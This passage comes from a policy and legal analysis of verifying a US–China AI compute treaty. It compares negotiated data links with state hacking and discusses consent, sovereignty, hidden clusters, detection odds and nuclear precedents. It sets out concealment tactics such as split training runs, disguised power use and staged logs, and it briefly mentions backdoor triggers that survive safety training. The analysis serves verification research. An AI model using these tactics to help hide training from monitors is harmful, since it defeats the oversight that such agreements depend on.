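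| Leaving software that could stop a training run | Unlawful | Disputed | Probably lawful until someone uses it |
| Stopping the run | Unlawful | Probably unlawful | Unlawful if it coerces the government |
| Reading agreed data over a treaty link | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

A treaty link is lawful on every view, but only on the strictest does it replace something clearly unlawful.

The African Union adopted the strictest view in January 2024 on behalf of its 55 members. It considers "any unauthorized access" by a state to another state's computer infrastructure unlawful, however little harm it causes, according to the text in *Common position of the African Union (2024)* from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center. France and Iran take similar positions. Just Security's *Austria’s Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* adds that China has said no state should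 engage in cyber espionage, while Canada, New Zealand and the United States have argued that international law does not regulate pure espionage.

Terry thinks the African statement makes the Tallinn position very hard to sustain, but the number of governments is less decisive than that suggests. *Mapping the Position…* finds that 27 states individually and the 55 African Union members jointly have stated a position on sovereignty in cyberspace, so about two thirds of them spoke through a single document. Among NATO's 32 members, 27 had stated a position by early 2026, ten of them only through a European Union declaration, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. Most treat sovereignty as a rule, but most would also see no breach where the effects are negligible. Customary law is not decided by majority vote, and the practice of the states most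 affected counts for more.

Of the two governments in Daley's agreement, Washington has taken a public stance that makes it hard to call a Chinese intrusion into an American data center unlawful. Beijing publicly condemns such intrusions, but other governments widely accuse China of carrying them out. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, argues that this hypocrisy leaves the rule against them intact. Under a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice, a state weakens a customary rule by claiming a right to break it, but not by breaking it and denying it, as China has usually done.

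Tolerated hacking might weaken the rule against intrusion more than secret spying does. If two leading powers treated hacking into data centers as normal, other states could cite their practice as evidence that the law permits it. A treaty could avoid this by presenting remote access as an exception the two governments had made for each other.

### Why AI may change governments' interests

A state that rejects the strict rule keeps its freedom to enter other countries' networks but gives up a legal ground for objecting when they enter its own. Kurosaki argues that this trade-off favored the United States as long as it was the stronger hacker, and that AI is making it less favorable. In 2015 intruders copied the background records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, and American officials suspected China. A former director of both the CIA and the National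 Security Agency called the operation "honorable espionage work."

A government would find it harder to be so relaxed about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Someone who steals them has the capability itself, whereas the stolen personnel files only contained information. But the original model keeps working after the theft, so there is no damage of the kind that counts under the Tallinn approach. The theft also doesn't force the victim's government to do anything, so it is difficult to fit under the British approach.

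Governments have begun to treat AI systems as national assets. The Biden administration imposed the first export control on advanced model weights, but the next administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. A British government plan calls AI computing infrastructure "critical strategic assets." In June 2026 an American executive order directed federal agencies to prioritize defending AI systems. Kurosaki points out that governments with such policies treat the theft of AI assets as wrong, though their own legal positions give them no clear basis for saying so.

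The United States has used indictments and sanctions against state hackers for a decade, which some take to show that it doesn't need a legal finding. Kurosaki answers that these measures penalize hackers only after the theft, and that they rest on each country's domestic law, so they don't give allies a shared basis for a stronger response. The further prediction that customary law is moving toward the strict rule is less convincing, because export controls and executive orders are not statements about international law, and the NATO positions of early 2026 still leave room for intrusions with negligible effects.

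Negotiated access is more valuable to governments that want stronger legal protection. A government that declared all unauthorized entry unlawful would be condemning its own hacking to check a rival's compliance, so it would need an authorized way to check. A government that would rather keep hacking has reason to leave the law vague, and would gain little from having a lawful treaty channel.

### What consent covers

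The basic rule on consent is Article 20 of the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments*, by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. If a state validly consents to an act by another state, the act is not wrongful toward the consenting state, provided it "remains within the limits of that consent." A state that relies on consent to excuse its conduct has to prove that the excuse applies.

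Consent is valid only if the state actually expresses it and an official with the right authority gives it freely. It isn't enough that the government would have agreed if asked. Which official has that authority depends on the subject. For example, only the head of a diplomatic mission can let the host country's officers into an embassy, and an energy regulator probably could not admit a foreign government to a country's AI clusters.

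Silent toleration of hacking does not meet this standard. A government that knows of an intrusion and lets it pass may lose the right to complain about it later, but it can still object to the next one. Written permission would be better, as in the draft treaty that counts "cyber" capabilities among national technical means. But its limits would be hard to define. Hackers usually have to explore a network before finding the file they want, so permission to look for evidence of a training run might have to cover nearly every system in the building.

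A treaty right is more secure than permission for a single occasion because it supplies the permissive rule that the court required in 1927, and a government cannot simply withdraw it between sessions. Ordinary consent would still be useful for anything beyond the treaty's terms, such as extending a session by two days.

The limits on consent can be strict. A state that lets another country's commercial aircraft cross its airspace has not agreed to aircraft carrying troops, and a state that lets foreign soldiers stay for a year has not agreed to two. But breaking a condition does not always cancel the consent. For example, a visiting army that fails to pay its rent owes the money but does not become an occupying force.

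Suppose a treaty allows an observing party to receive hourly power readings and a chip count from one facility for 96 hours, and requires a report within 30 days. The observing party could go wrong in several ways:

- It delivers the report a week late. It has broken a condition, but the session itself was lawful.
- It stays connected for 120 hours. The last 24 hours fall outside the consent.
- It finds a way to open the job scheduler, which is not on the list. Everything it reads there falls outside the consent, even in the first hour.

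If the United States used the link to open the scheduler, it would breach the treaty whether or not it also violated sovereignty. It could not defend itself by arguing that international law leaves espionage unregulated, because it would have broken a specific promise about the link. The treaty therefore gives the observed party a protection that customary law may not. But the promise would not cover a break-in by another route unless the treaty said so.

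A breach would also allow the observed party to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that a wronged state may use to make the other side stop. For example, it might suspend its own duty to host sessions. CCDCOE's *Scenario 09*, a worked legal case about economic spying, explains that the injured state must prove that the conditions for countermeasures exist, and that international courts tend to require clear and convincing evidence. A state that acts on an unfounded accusation may itself be breaking the law. The host should therefore log everything that crosses the link, including instructions from the other side.

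Consent also binds only the state that gives it. If an American company ran a large cluster in a third country, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not give Chinese observers the right to connect to it unless the host country also agreed.

Governments sometimes dispute which of them is entitled to consent. Jones (2021), in *Making a Better Treaty on Open Skies*, describes how Russia, after annexing Crimea from Ukraine, designated an airfield there as a refueling site for observation flights. The treaty's other members refused to use it because doing so would have meant accepting Russian sovereignty over Crimea. A list of AI facilities could raise the same problem for chips in Taiwan, where Beijing and Taipei might each claim the right to admit observers.

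### Companies that have not agreed

Private companies own many of the important clusters, and an agreement between governments does not settle what those companies are entitled to. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* and similar technical surveys contain little about this. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a more recent catalogue of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, explicitly excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty problems from its assessment.

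International law gives companies little protection against foreign spying. Chatham House, a British policy institute, considers that hacking a single private company usually does not interfere with the functions reserved to a state, and so violates neither sovereignty nor the ban on intervention. Its example is a 2014 attack that wiped hard drives at the Sands casino in the United States. Iran was suspected, but the American government treated the attack as a crime and did not accuse any state of breaking international law.

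Chatham House regards protecting critical infrastructure as a state function, even where private firms own it. A government could therefore strengthen its legal claim by designating AI data centers as critical infrastructure. Austria would protect companies more directly, having stated in 2024 that industrial espionage against corporations may violate sovereignty (CCDCOE, *National position of Austria (2024)*). Just Security points out that this goes beyond Austria's own general test, since a company's trade secrets are not a function of government.

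A company hacked by a foreign state has few remedies against that state. CCDCOE considers it unclear whether the company could sue the state in a domestic court or bring a claim under an investment treaty. Under negotiated access, the company could bring a claim against its own government, which would be easier. A laboratory might argue that the government had given away the laboratory's trade secrets, and a cloud provider might argue that the government had forced it to break its confidentiality promises to customers.

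Existing laws may forbid the transfer. Kurosaki lists Russian rules on keeping data in the country, China's Data Security Law of 2021 and the European Union's limits on sending personal data abroad. These laws may well cover records of what customers ran on a cluster, though perhaps not power readings. If a court upheld a company's refusal to send the data, the government could be in breach of the treaty even though the company had obeyed the law.

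In Daley's agreement, national law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A law that had to support foreign sessions would need several more provisions:

- Operators must accept the measuring equipment, keep it powered and leave it alone.
- The government may send the listed data abroad despite other laws on secrecy, exports and privacy.
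- Customers cannot sue an operator for supplying data that the treaty requires.
- An operator can ask a judge to rule quickly on whether a request goes beyond the list.
- The government pays compensation if a session exposes trade secrets.

The right to go to a judge would be the hardest of these to design. If every objection stopped a session, an operator hiding a forbidden run could use the courts to gain time. One solution would be to let the sealed device keep recording while the judge decided whether to release the data.

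### The Budapest Convention

Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty opened for signature in 2001, lets the authorities of one member state obtain data stored in another without asking that state's government, if they have the lawful and voluntary consent of someone entitled to disclose the data. An investigator could, for example, get records directly from a willing company abroad.

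Terry reports that China and Russia rejected the convention because they considered this provision a violation of sovereignty, and treats their objection as evidence that both governments support the strict rule against unauthorized access. The objection fits China's stated position, but rejecting one provision in a treaty on crime is fairly indirect evidence of a view on espionage.

A treaty under which Beijing itself agreed to each type of reading would avoid the objection, but a scheme that relied on companies alone would not. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is close to such a scheme, because a cloud company's data can reach an American agency without the agreement of the country where the chips are.

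Voluntary consent by companies would also be a poor basis for checking compliance. A witness in a criminal case may have no reason to protect the suspect, but a laboratory doing secret work for its government would have a strong reason to refuse access, and the government could say that the decision was the laboratory's. An AI treaty therefore needs the state's consent and a domestic law that requires operators to give access.

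### Telling an inspector from a saboteur

Because hackers who can read a data center's logs may also be able to stop its work, a victim cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. Giovannelli (2024), in *Handling cyberspace's state of intermediacy through existing international law*, notes that the same malware can often be used for theft, spying or sabotage. Costa Rica argues that espionage may sometimes breach sovereignty because malware that has entered a system remains a threat to it. Officials had the same worry about Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that gained access to American critical infrastructure without doing immediate damage.

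A state may break into a rival's network only to protect itself, but the rival cannot see that motive and has to consider the worst one. The rival's response may then look like preparation for an attack, so two governments that want to avoid conflict can still move toward it. The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls this problem the cybersecurity dilemma.

A victim may react strongly even if it thinks sabotage is unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator would lose $100 million if an intruder sabotaged its training run, and that shutting the cluster down to remove the intruder would cost $5 million and prevent the loss. Shutting down is worthwhile if the chance of sabotage is above 5 ÷ 100, or 5 percent. If the operator believes that nine intruders in ten are only checking compliance, it still faces a 10 percent chance of sabotage, so it shuts down. Its government may also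 put malware into the other side's clusters as insurance.

An operator that finds an intruder in its AI cluster halfway through a training run may also wonder whether it can trust the finished model, even after the cleanup. Someone who can alter the training data can teach a model harmful behavior that appears only when it meets a particular trigger. Kurosaki cites research in which such behavior persisted through standard safety training.

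Tolerating intrusion makes an intruder's purpose even harder to judge, because a saboteur caught in the network can claim to have been checking compliance with the treaty. A government that agrees to tolerate hacking also gives up some of its freedom to respond to intrusions that turn out to be hostile.

With a declared link, the host knows what equipment is in the building, who receives the data and when. Nobody can use a one-way link from a power meter to send commands to the computers that train the model. In the example, lowering the chance of sabotage through the link from 10 percent to 1 percent would remove the reason to shut down. The host could also treat any other foreign software in the building with more suspicion, although its rival might still be spying for ordinary reasons.

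Data from a read-only link can still help an attacker. When the United States left Open Skies, the Trump administration accused Russia of using its flights to choose targets among American infrastructure. Jones gives this complaint little weight, because American negotiators had insisted on flights over any part of a country, and every member used the flights the same way. That is a good answer to a charge of cheating, but the images could still do harm. Power readings could similarly show an attacker which cluster was busiest and how long a large run had been going.

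Jones also says that members could use the images for any purpose, whereas Article IX of the treaty restricts their use to the treaty's purposes. An AI agreement could state more plainly that no one may use the data for military targeting, but the host could not check whether others obeyed.

The timing of sessions can also cause alarm. If the observing party suddenly asked to see several clusters during a military crisis, the host might think the observer was choosing targets. The host might then disconnect the link as a precaution, and the observing party might conclude that the host was hiding a run. Scheduling sessions at random would help, because their timing would then reveal nothing about either side's intentions. The parties would still need a separate procedure for urgent requests, which would be the most likely to be misread.

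### One accusation made in two ways

Secret intelligence is often hard to use as evidence. Jones observes that a government may know something from its intelligence services but be unable to prove it without revealing how it found out. Open Skies data, by contrast, are meant to be shared, and their origin is assured. In a 2020 statement that Jones quotes, Joe Biden said the Obama administration and its partners had used Open Skies flights and imagery to support Ukraine, disprove Russian disinformation and show the world what Russia was doing.

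The cluster from the earlier example performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Suppose its government declares a training run of 90 days, or 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below a threshold of 4 × 10²⁵, but the run lasts 130 days and reaches about 4.5 × 10²⁵. It crosses the threshold on day 116.

In one version, the rival's hackers have copied the job scheduler's log, which identifies the run and shows that the same job used all 10,000 chips for 130 days. For the accusing government, that is close to conclusive. But it would probably lose its source if it showed the log to anyone, and the accused government could call the file a forgery, since other countries have no independent copy to compare it with. The accused government can also make the break-in the issue, as Khrushchev did with the U-2 flight.

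The accuser could keep the log secret and announce only its conclusion. States often do something similar when they blame each other for cyberattacks, and ComplexDiscovery notes that international law does not oblige them to disclose their evidence. But an announcement without evidence will mostly persuade governments that already trust the accuser.

In the other version, a sealed meter has recorded the building's power use and signed each reading. The readings show that the cluster drew as much power on day 130 as on day 60. Other members can check the signatures, and the accused government has its own copy of the data, so it can't easily claim its rival invented the readings. The accuser can show them without exposing a secret source, and the meter keeps working afterward.

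The readings prove much less than the log, though. The accused government can say that training stopped on day 90 and that the chips have been answering customers' questions since. Power use alone may not refute this. The accuser would have to request more detailed data, such as the volume of traffic between the chips, which should fall when a large training run ends. If the treaty gives the accuser a right to those data, the accused has to supply them or refuse in front of the other members. If the treaty covers only power, the accusation may go no further, and the readings would probably not be clear and convincing enough to justify countermeasures.

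An accuser that has the stolen log could also use it to decide what to request, in this case the traffic records from day 91 onward, and then base its public case entirely on the treaty data. The accused might suspect a leak but would have much less chance of finding it. This works only if the treaty covers the right facility and measurements.

The treaty would also have to say who may see the evidence. After the United States left Open Skies, Russia asked the remaining members for assurances that they would not pass images to Washington, and Jones reports that they were reluctant to agree. AI data would cause a similar dispute over publication, because a government might accept that thirty others can see a laboratory's power use but object to the laboratory's competitors seeing it. The parties should settle this before anyone makes an accusation. They could, for instance, let any member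 publish the coarse signed totals and require the host's permission to release the rest.

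## Hidden facilities and false data

A treaty link can deliver genuine, detailed data and still miss a violation in another building. Adam Segal, who then ran the digital policy program at the Council on Foreign Relations, raised this objection in the Code and Dagger article on a cyber version of Open Skies. If a country gave inspectors access to one server, he asked, "how would the inspecting country know there were not others?" He thought Open Skies worked partly because it looked at limited things in limited regions, whereas cyberspace has "too many devices in too many places doing too many things."

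An Open Skies aircraft could fly over any point of a country's territory, so its crew could photograph bases the host had never mentioned. A photograph of an airfield also showed whatever stood next to it. But a network connection reaches only the equipment it is plugged into, so a country could get perfect readings from 40 declared data centers and learn nothing from them about an undeclared one.

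The objection is weaker for AI clusters than for the servers Segal had in mind, because a large training run needs thousands of scarce chips and several megawatts of power. Other methods may therefore find facilities that the treaty link cannot reach.

### What each method could detect

A government that wanted to break Daley's agreement could train its model at an undeclared facility, split the work among several sites, or disguise the work at a declared one.

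| Concealment | Negotiated access | Intrusion | Satellites, records and insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared facility | No readings from the site, but a chip register may show that chips are missing | Orders, messages and bills, if hackers find the right network | Good for large sites, poor for small ones |
| Work split among sites | Traffic and unexplained machine time, at declared sites only | Messages that coordinate the sites | Each site looks ordinary, but more people know the secret |
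| False conditions at a declared site | Depends on how hard the readings are to imitate | Internal job records, unless the operator has staged them | Very little, except from insiders |

Satellites can find a large undeclared facility without anyone's help. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and gives off as much heat, but fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that it would need cooling towers or large water chillers, which few buildings of that size have. Software that looks for data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container.

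Nobody had deliberately hidden the sites in that test. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a government does try to hide its facilities, other countries cannot rule out secret ones with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though one with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Electricity records are of limited help in finding hidden facilities. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out in a utility's accounts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The observing party would also have to get the utility's cooperation or steal the records.

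Counting chips may work better than looking for buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach because fewer than 20 factories make AI chips and most data centers do other work. If a register recorded each new chip as it left the factory, the observing party could subtract the chips at declared sites from the total and ask where the rest were. Negotiated access would then help expose undeclared sites indirectly, by making the count at declared sites reliable.

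Existing chips would leave a large gap in such a register. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI had located the buildings that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million chips to an owner. The paper estimates that analysts could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips each.

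Some of the missing chips are probably in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of all the computing power China had. These chips got past customs controls meant to stop them, so customs data would be a weak basis for a register. Beijing might also leave the chips off its list to avoid exposing the smuggling.

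Hackers may be able to find a hidden site without breaking into it, by reading its suppliers' order books, its utility's billing records or its engineers' messages to colleagues elsewhere. But they first have to guess which supplier or engineer to target, and they may need a lead from a satellite or an insider.

Satellites detect small facilities poorly, so splitting a training run among many sites can help hide it. Scher and Thiergart describe a run needing 100,000 H100s, divided among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Each center would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but a government determined to cheat could easily afford to pay, say, 30 percent more. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a warning from Epoch AI that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant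 amount of computing power.

But every extra site is another chance to make a mistake. If the observing party had a 5 percent chance of finding each of the 20 sites, and the discoveries were independent, it would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). With a 2 percent chance per site, the figure would be 33 percent. One discovery may also lead to others, because the sites probably share a buyer and have to exchange data. For declared sites, the treaty could require measurement of the traffic leaving each building and limit unexplained machine time across the country. Hackers might still intercept messages between undeclared sites.

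At a declared site, an operator can leave the sealed sensors alone and change what they measure, so that the readings are authentic but misleading. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether power data can expose training that an operator is trying to disguise. Its detector wrongly flagged about 1 percent of the five-minute windows in which no training took place. It worked against most of the disguises, and those that hampered it made the training slower or less efficient.

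Small differences in how often the detector flags a window add up over a long run. A day has 288 windows, so a facility that isn't training should produce about three flags, while a disguised run that triggered the detector in 3 percent of windows would produce about nine. If the windows were independent, a facility that isn't training would reach nine on only about 0.3 percent of days. But 25 of the disguised runs in the study left so little trace that the main long-run test would not have flagged them however long the monitoring lasted.

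Hacking has its clearest advantage here. An intruder who reached the job scheduler could see what the chips were really doing, and an employee willing to talk could also reveal it.

### How long a secret AI project could last

The most detailed recent estimates of secret projects come from *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the agreement, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence, even if the United States carried out its side of the plan well. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, out of about 200 million worldwide.

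Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the plan, say that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. This is reassuring if the aim is to prevent a secret project from taking the lead, but much less so for an agreement based on a compute threshold. At 40 percent of full speed, 500,000 H100s would cross the 4 × 10²⁵ threshold from the earlier example in about 56 hours.

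Better training methods also let a secret project do more with the same chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training becomes about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needs 10,000 chips today might need only about 1,100 in two years. A secret project can copy published methods but still has to get its own chips. The scenario therefore limits progress in training methods, and the open projects improve mainly by adding computing power.

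The authors are confident that no secret project would still exist by 2040 in their scenario, partly because they expect better lie detectors and ways to verify AI work without exposing secrets. They are less sure without these tools, but still think a project of that size would very probably be discovered. An agreement signed now could not rely on these tools.

A hidden project also needs to stay secret only until it finishes. Suppose the observing party has a 30 percent chance (an invented figure) of finding a hidden site each year. About half of such sites would still be secret after two years. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 117 days to cross the threshold, and the chance of finding it in that time is only 11 percent. A cluster of 500,000 chips would leave almost no time to find it after training began, so the observing party would need to notice the missing chips, the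 construction or the new power supply beforehand.

### The easiest way to cheat

A government planning to cheat will compare the available methods and choose the one most likely to succeed at acceptable expense and risk. Suppose inspectors catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites, but the observing party finds hidden sites only 30 percent of the time. If success is worth 1 to the cheater, the penalty that makes cheating unprofitable must exceed about 0.053 (0.05 ÷ 0.95) at a declared site and about 2.3 (0.7 ÷ 0.3) at a hidden one.

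The cheater would therefore use a hidden site, so raising the 95 percent figure to 99 percent would not change its decision. Raising the chance of finding hidden sites from 30 to 40 percent, however, would reduce the penalty needed to deter it from 2.3 to 1.5.

Monitoring declared sites is still useful because it makes cheating harder. A government that could otherwise train a forbidden model on its best clusters with its usual staff has to assemble chips, power and engineers in secret, and probably has to accept a smaller cluster. That may be enough to deter a government that expects only a modest gain.

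Nuclear inspectors face the same imbalance. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites a target, based on IAEA standards, of about a 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material. The paper infers that about 10 percent of undeclared enrichment would go undetected, which seems too optimistic. Inspectors can weigh declared material and compare it with the records, but they have neither at a secret plant.

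### Combining several weak methods

The observing party does not have to rely on a single method to find hidden sites. Suppose it has four, such as satellite images, power data, customs records and insiders, and each has a 20 percent chance of finding a particular site. If they are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, so the chance that at least one finds it is 59 percent. Adding intrusion, also with a 20 percent chance, raises the total to 67 percent:

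1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Intrusion adds only 8 percentage points because it matters only when the other four methods have failed. Giving it up would therefore lose less than its own 20 percent success rate suggests. Wasil and colleagues also recommend layering imperfect methods.

These figures are illustrative, and real detection methods are not independent. Putting a cluster underground hides it from both ordinary and thermal cameras, and one front company can disguise both payments and shipments.

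Suppose half of secret projects are careless, and each method has a 35 percent chance of finding them. The other half are careful, and each method has only a 5 percent chance. The average is still 20 percent, but the combined chances are lower:

| Methods used | Careless project | Careful project | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four without intrusion | 82% | 19% | 50% |
| Five with intrusion | 88% | 23% | 56% |
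| Five, if intrusion works equally well on both (20%) | 86% | 35% | 60% |

The last row shows that hacking would be hardest to replace if a well-hidden site is just as exposed to hackers as a careless one. In that case, giving up hacking reduces the chance of catching a careful project from 35 to 19 percent. If the precautions that defeat satellites and customs officers also keep out hackers, the chance falls only from 23 to 19 percent. The careful projects matter most, because a state that expects a search can choose to be careful.

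No realistic combination of verification measures gives a 100 percent chance of detection. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws lessons for AI from nuclear verification and warns against planning around the worst case, a standard that hardly any agreement could meet. Whether a 50 or 60 percent chance is enough depends on how much one undetected run could change. That is a political judgment, like the choice between three inspections and seven.

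### How secret nuclear sites came to light

Four nuclear cases give some evidence about which methods find hidden programs. The public record may understate the role of hacking, because intelligence agencies rarely reveal how they learned something.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on a bomb in buildings it had not declared. American planners began the air war with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. An Iraqi defector described a program to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, and satellites photographed Iraqis moving the equipment. In June 1991 inspectors followed these leads and photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi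 guards fired warning shots. That September another team found documents on weapon design in Baghdad.

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility at Natanz, but misidentified its purpose. Private analysts in Washington then found the site in commercial satellite images and recognized it as a probable enrichment plant, and IAEA officials visited in February 2003. American officials have said they already knew about the site, and some reports suggest that a foreign intelligence service gave the group its information. The original source is therefore unclear and could have been an intercepted message, although the information that became public came from the exiles, the images and the visit.

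Iran argued that it had broken no rule, because its agreement at the time required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by requiring governments to declare a large cluster when construction starts, rather than shortly before the first training run.

The Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in September 2007 is the best case for intrusion. American satellites had photographed the building during construction, but Syria had disguised its shape and analysts could not tell what it was for. Photographs from inside showed that it was a reactor. Der Spiegel reported in 2009 that Israeli agents had put spying software on a Syrian official's laptop in a London hotel in late 2006. The New Yorker reported in 2012 that they had got the photographs from a computer at the Vienna home of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission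 in March 2007. The accounts disagree about the place and date, but both describe agents getting physical access to a computer outside Syria, and neither describes hackers breaking into the reactor's own network.

The stolen files resolved a question about the building that satellite images had raised but could not settle. A treaty limited to declared facilities would not have helped, because Syria had not declared the building. The files were useful only because the official had kept photographs of the secret site on a personal computer.

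In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran, cut open safes and stole a large part of Iran's archive on its past nuclear weapons work. They took paper and discs, and did not need to hack anything. Most of the documents described work from before 2004, so they came too late to serve as a warning. Iran dismissed them as forgeries. The documents became more persuasive after IAEA inspectors took samples at undeclared locations linked to that work and found traces of uranium.

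In all four cases, the published evidence of discovery came from people, satellites, inspectors on the ground or physical theft. Copying files from a computer was decisive only in Syria, and even there satellites had already drawn attention to the building. None of the cases shows that remote hacking alone can find a hidden site. But they are imperfect evidence about AI, because Iraq's program predated the modern internet, and an AI project consists largely of computers and people who use them all day.

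Hidden AI work may also be harder to confirm afterwards. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, including at the bombed Syrian site, but a training run leaves no comparable trace. If the operator had already removed the chips, inspectors would find an empty building with an unusually large power supply and cooling system.

### What intruders can miss

The most sensitive projects may run on networks with no connection to the outside. Such networks can still be breached. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at Natanz, probably reached the plant's isolated computers on removable drives. But checking compliance is harder than sabotage, because an observer has to keep getting information out, probably for months, while a worm that only has to break something needs to get in once.

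Hackers can also lose access when an operator, unaware of the spying, replaces a server or changes a password. They may then need months to get back in, and during that time they cannot tell whether a project has stopped or moved. With a treaty link, both sides would at least know that the connection had failed.

Failing to find a secret project is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a secret project, and hackers have a 20 percent chance of finding one that exists. If the hackers find nothing, the estimate should fall only to about 8 percent. If all five methods in the earlier example find nothing, it should fall to about 3.5 percent.

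An operator can also plant false material. A stolen file lacks the safeguards against forged messages that sealed treaty sensors have. Tolerated hacking also makes stolen files less credible than usual, because the victim expects the theft. A government that knows its rival will read its job logs to check compliance has a strong incentive to prepare convincing fakes. To detect them, the hackers would need several independent ways into its systems so that they could compare what they found.

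Some critics doubt that espionage can track a rival's AI progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises this objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which requires each state to know when to sabotage the other. Chips and data centers are easiest to watch, but progress may come from better algorithms. Work is spread among many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence service can report it. The article also argues that the United States will probably have more difficulty tracking China's progress than China will have tracking American progress, because leading Chinese firms have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance, while security at American laboratories has been lax.

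The main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model performed unexpectedly well in January 2025 despite its relatively low cost. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the speed of DeepSeek's progress surprised many American national security officials and researchers. Hackers might still have been able to learn about the model in advance. American agencies may not have looked hard enough, or may have failed to see the importance of what they had.

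Negotiated access would probably have done no better with DeepSeek. Its training used much less computing power than that of leading American models, so it might well have fallen below the example's threshold and outside the agreement. The critique applies most strongly to attempts to measure how capable a rival's AI is. Daley's agreement has the narrower aim of establishing whether a rival is carrying out a large undeclared training run. Intruders have a better chance of detecting such a run, because it needs chips, power and many people for weeks or months.

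### Using treaty data to narrow the search

Supporters of negotiated access have a partial answer to Segal. If the treaty covers declared sites, intelligence services can spend more of their effort looking for hidden ones.

Suppose a service has 100 teams, with 70 watching known data centers and 30 searching for unknown ones, and the search has a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden site. If treaty data allowed the service to move 60 teams to the search, three times as many teams would be searching. If each group of 30 had an independent 30 percent chance, the chance of finding the site would rise to 66 percent (1 − 0.7³). The groups would often follow the same leads, so the real gain would be smaller. A third of the 36-point gain would still be 12 points, more than the 8 that intrusion added to the four independent methods.

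A list of declared sites also makes a suspicious building easier to judge. Without one, an observing party that finds a large cluster has to work out whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers. If the treaty requires governments to list every cluster above a certain size, an unlisted cluster above that size is a violation whatever it is doing. The intelligence service then only has to show that the building is full of AI chips. Satellites and customs records are much better suited to showing this than to identifying the work inside.

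The observing party would still need a way to follow up its suspicions. Daley proposes that a joint secretariat compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request managed access if the evidence points to a violation. Nuclear inspection changed in a similar way after Iraq. The Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states that accept it to provide more information and gives inspectors access to more places, including some that the state has not declared as nuclear facilities. An agreement that provided only a quota of sessions at declared sites would have the same weakness that Iraq exploited.

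The freed teams would include hackers, who could help search for hidden facilities by moving from the networks of declared data centers to those of chip dealers, builders and utilities. They could not do this if the treaty required all hacking to stop. The argument that negotiated access frees other means for the search is therefore stronger when access is combined with espionage than when it replaces espionage.

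## Whether governments would stop hacking

Negotiated access replaces hacking only if both governments have a reason to stop. Otherwise, they could give each other remote sessions and keep breaking into each other's networks. Each would have disclosed more than before without being any safer from intruders.

### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose the sessions are already running and each government secretly decides whether to hack as well. A year of hacking gives the hacker information that the treaty doesn't supply, worth 3 in invented units, and costs 1 in staff and tools. The victim loses 4 through stolen secrets, cleanup and the fear of sabotage. The American result comes first in each cell.

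| | China refrains | China hacks |
|---|---|---|
| United States refrains | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| United States hacks | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

If China refrains, the United States gets 2 by hacking and 0 by refraining. If China hacks, the United States gets −2 by hacking and −4 by refraining. Hacking is better by 2 either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore hack and get −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither hacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A pledge to refrain does not change these payoffs unless someone can check it, and a government cannot prove that none of its hackers is inside a foreign network.

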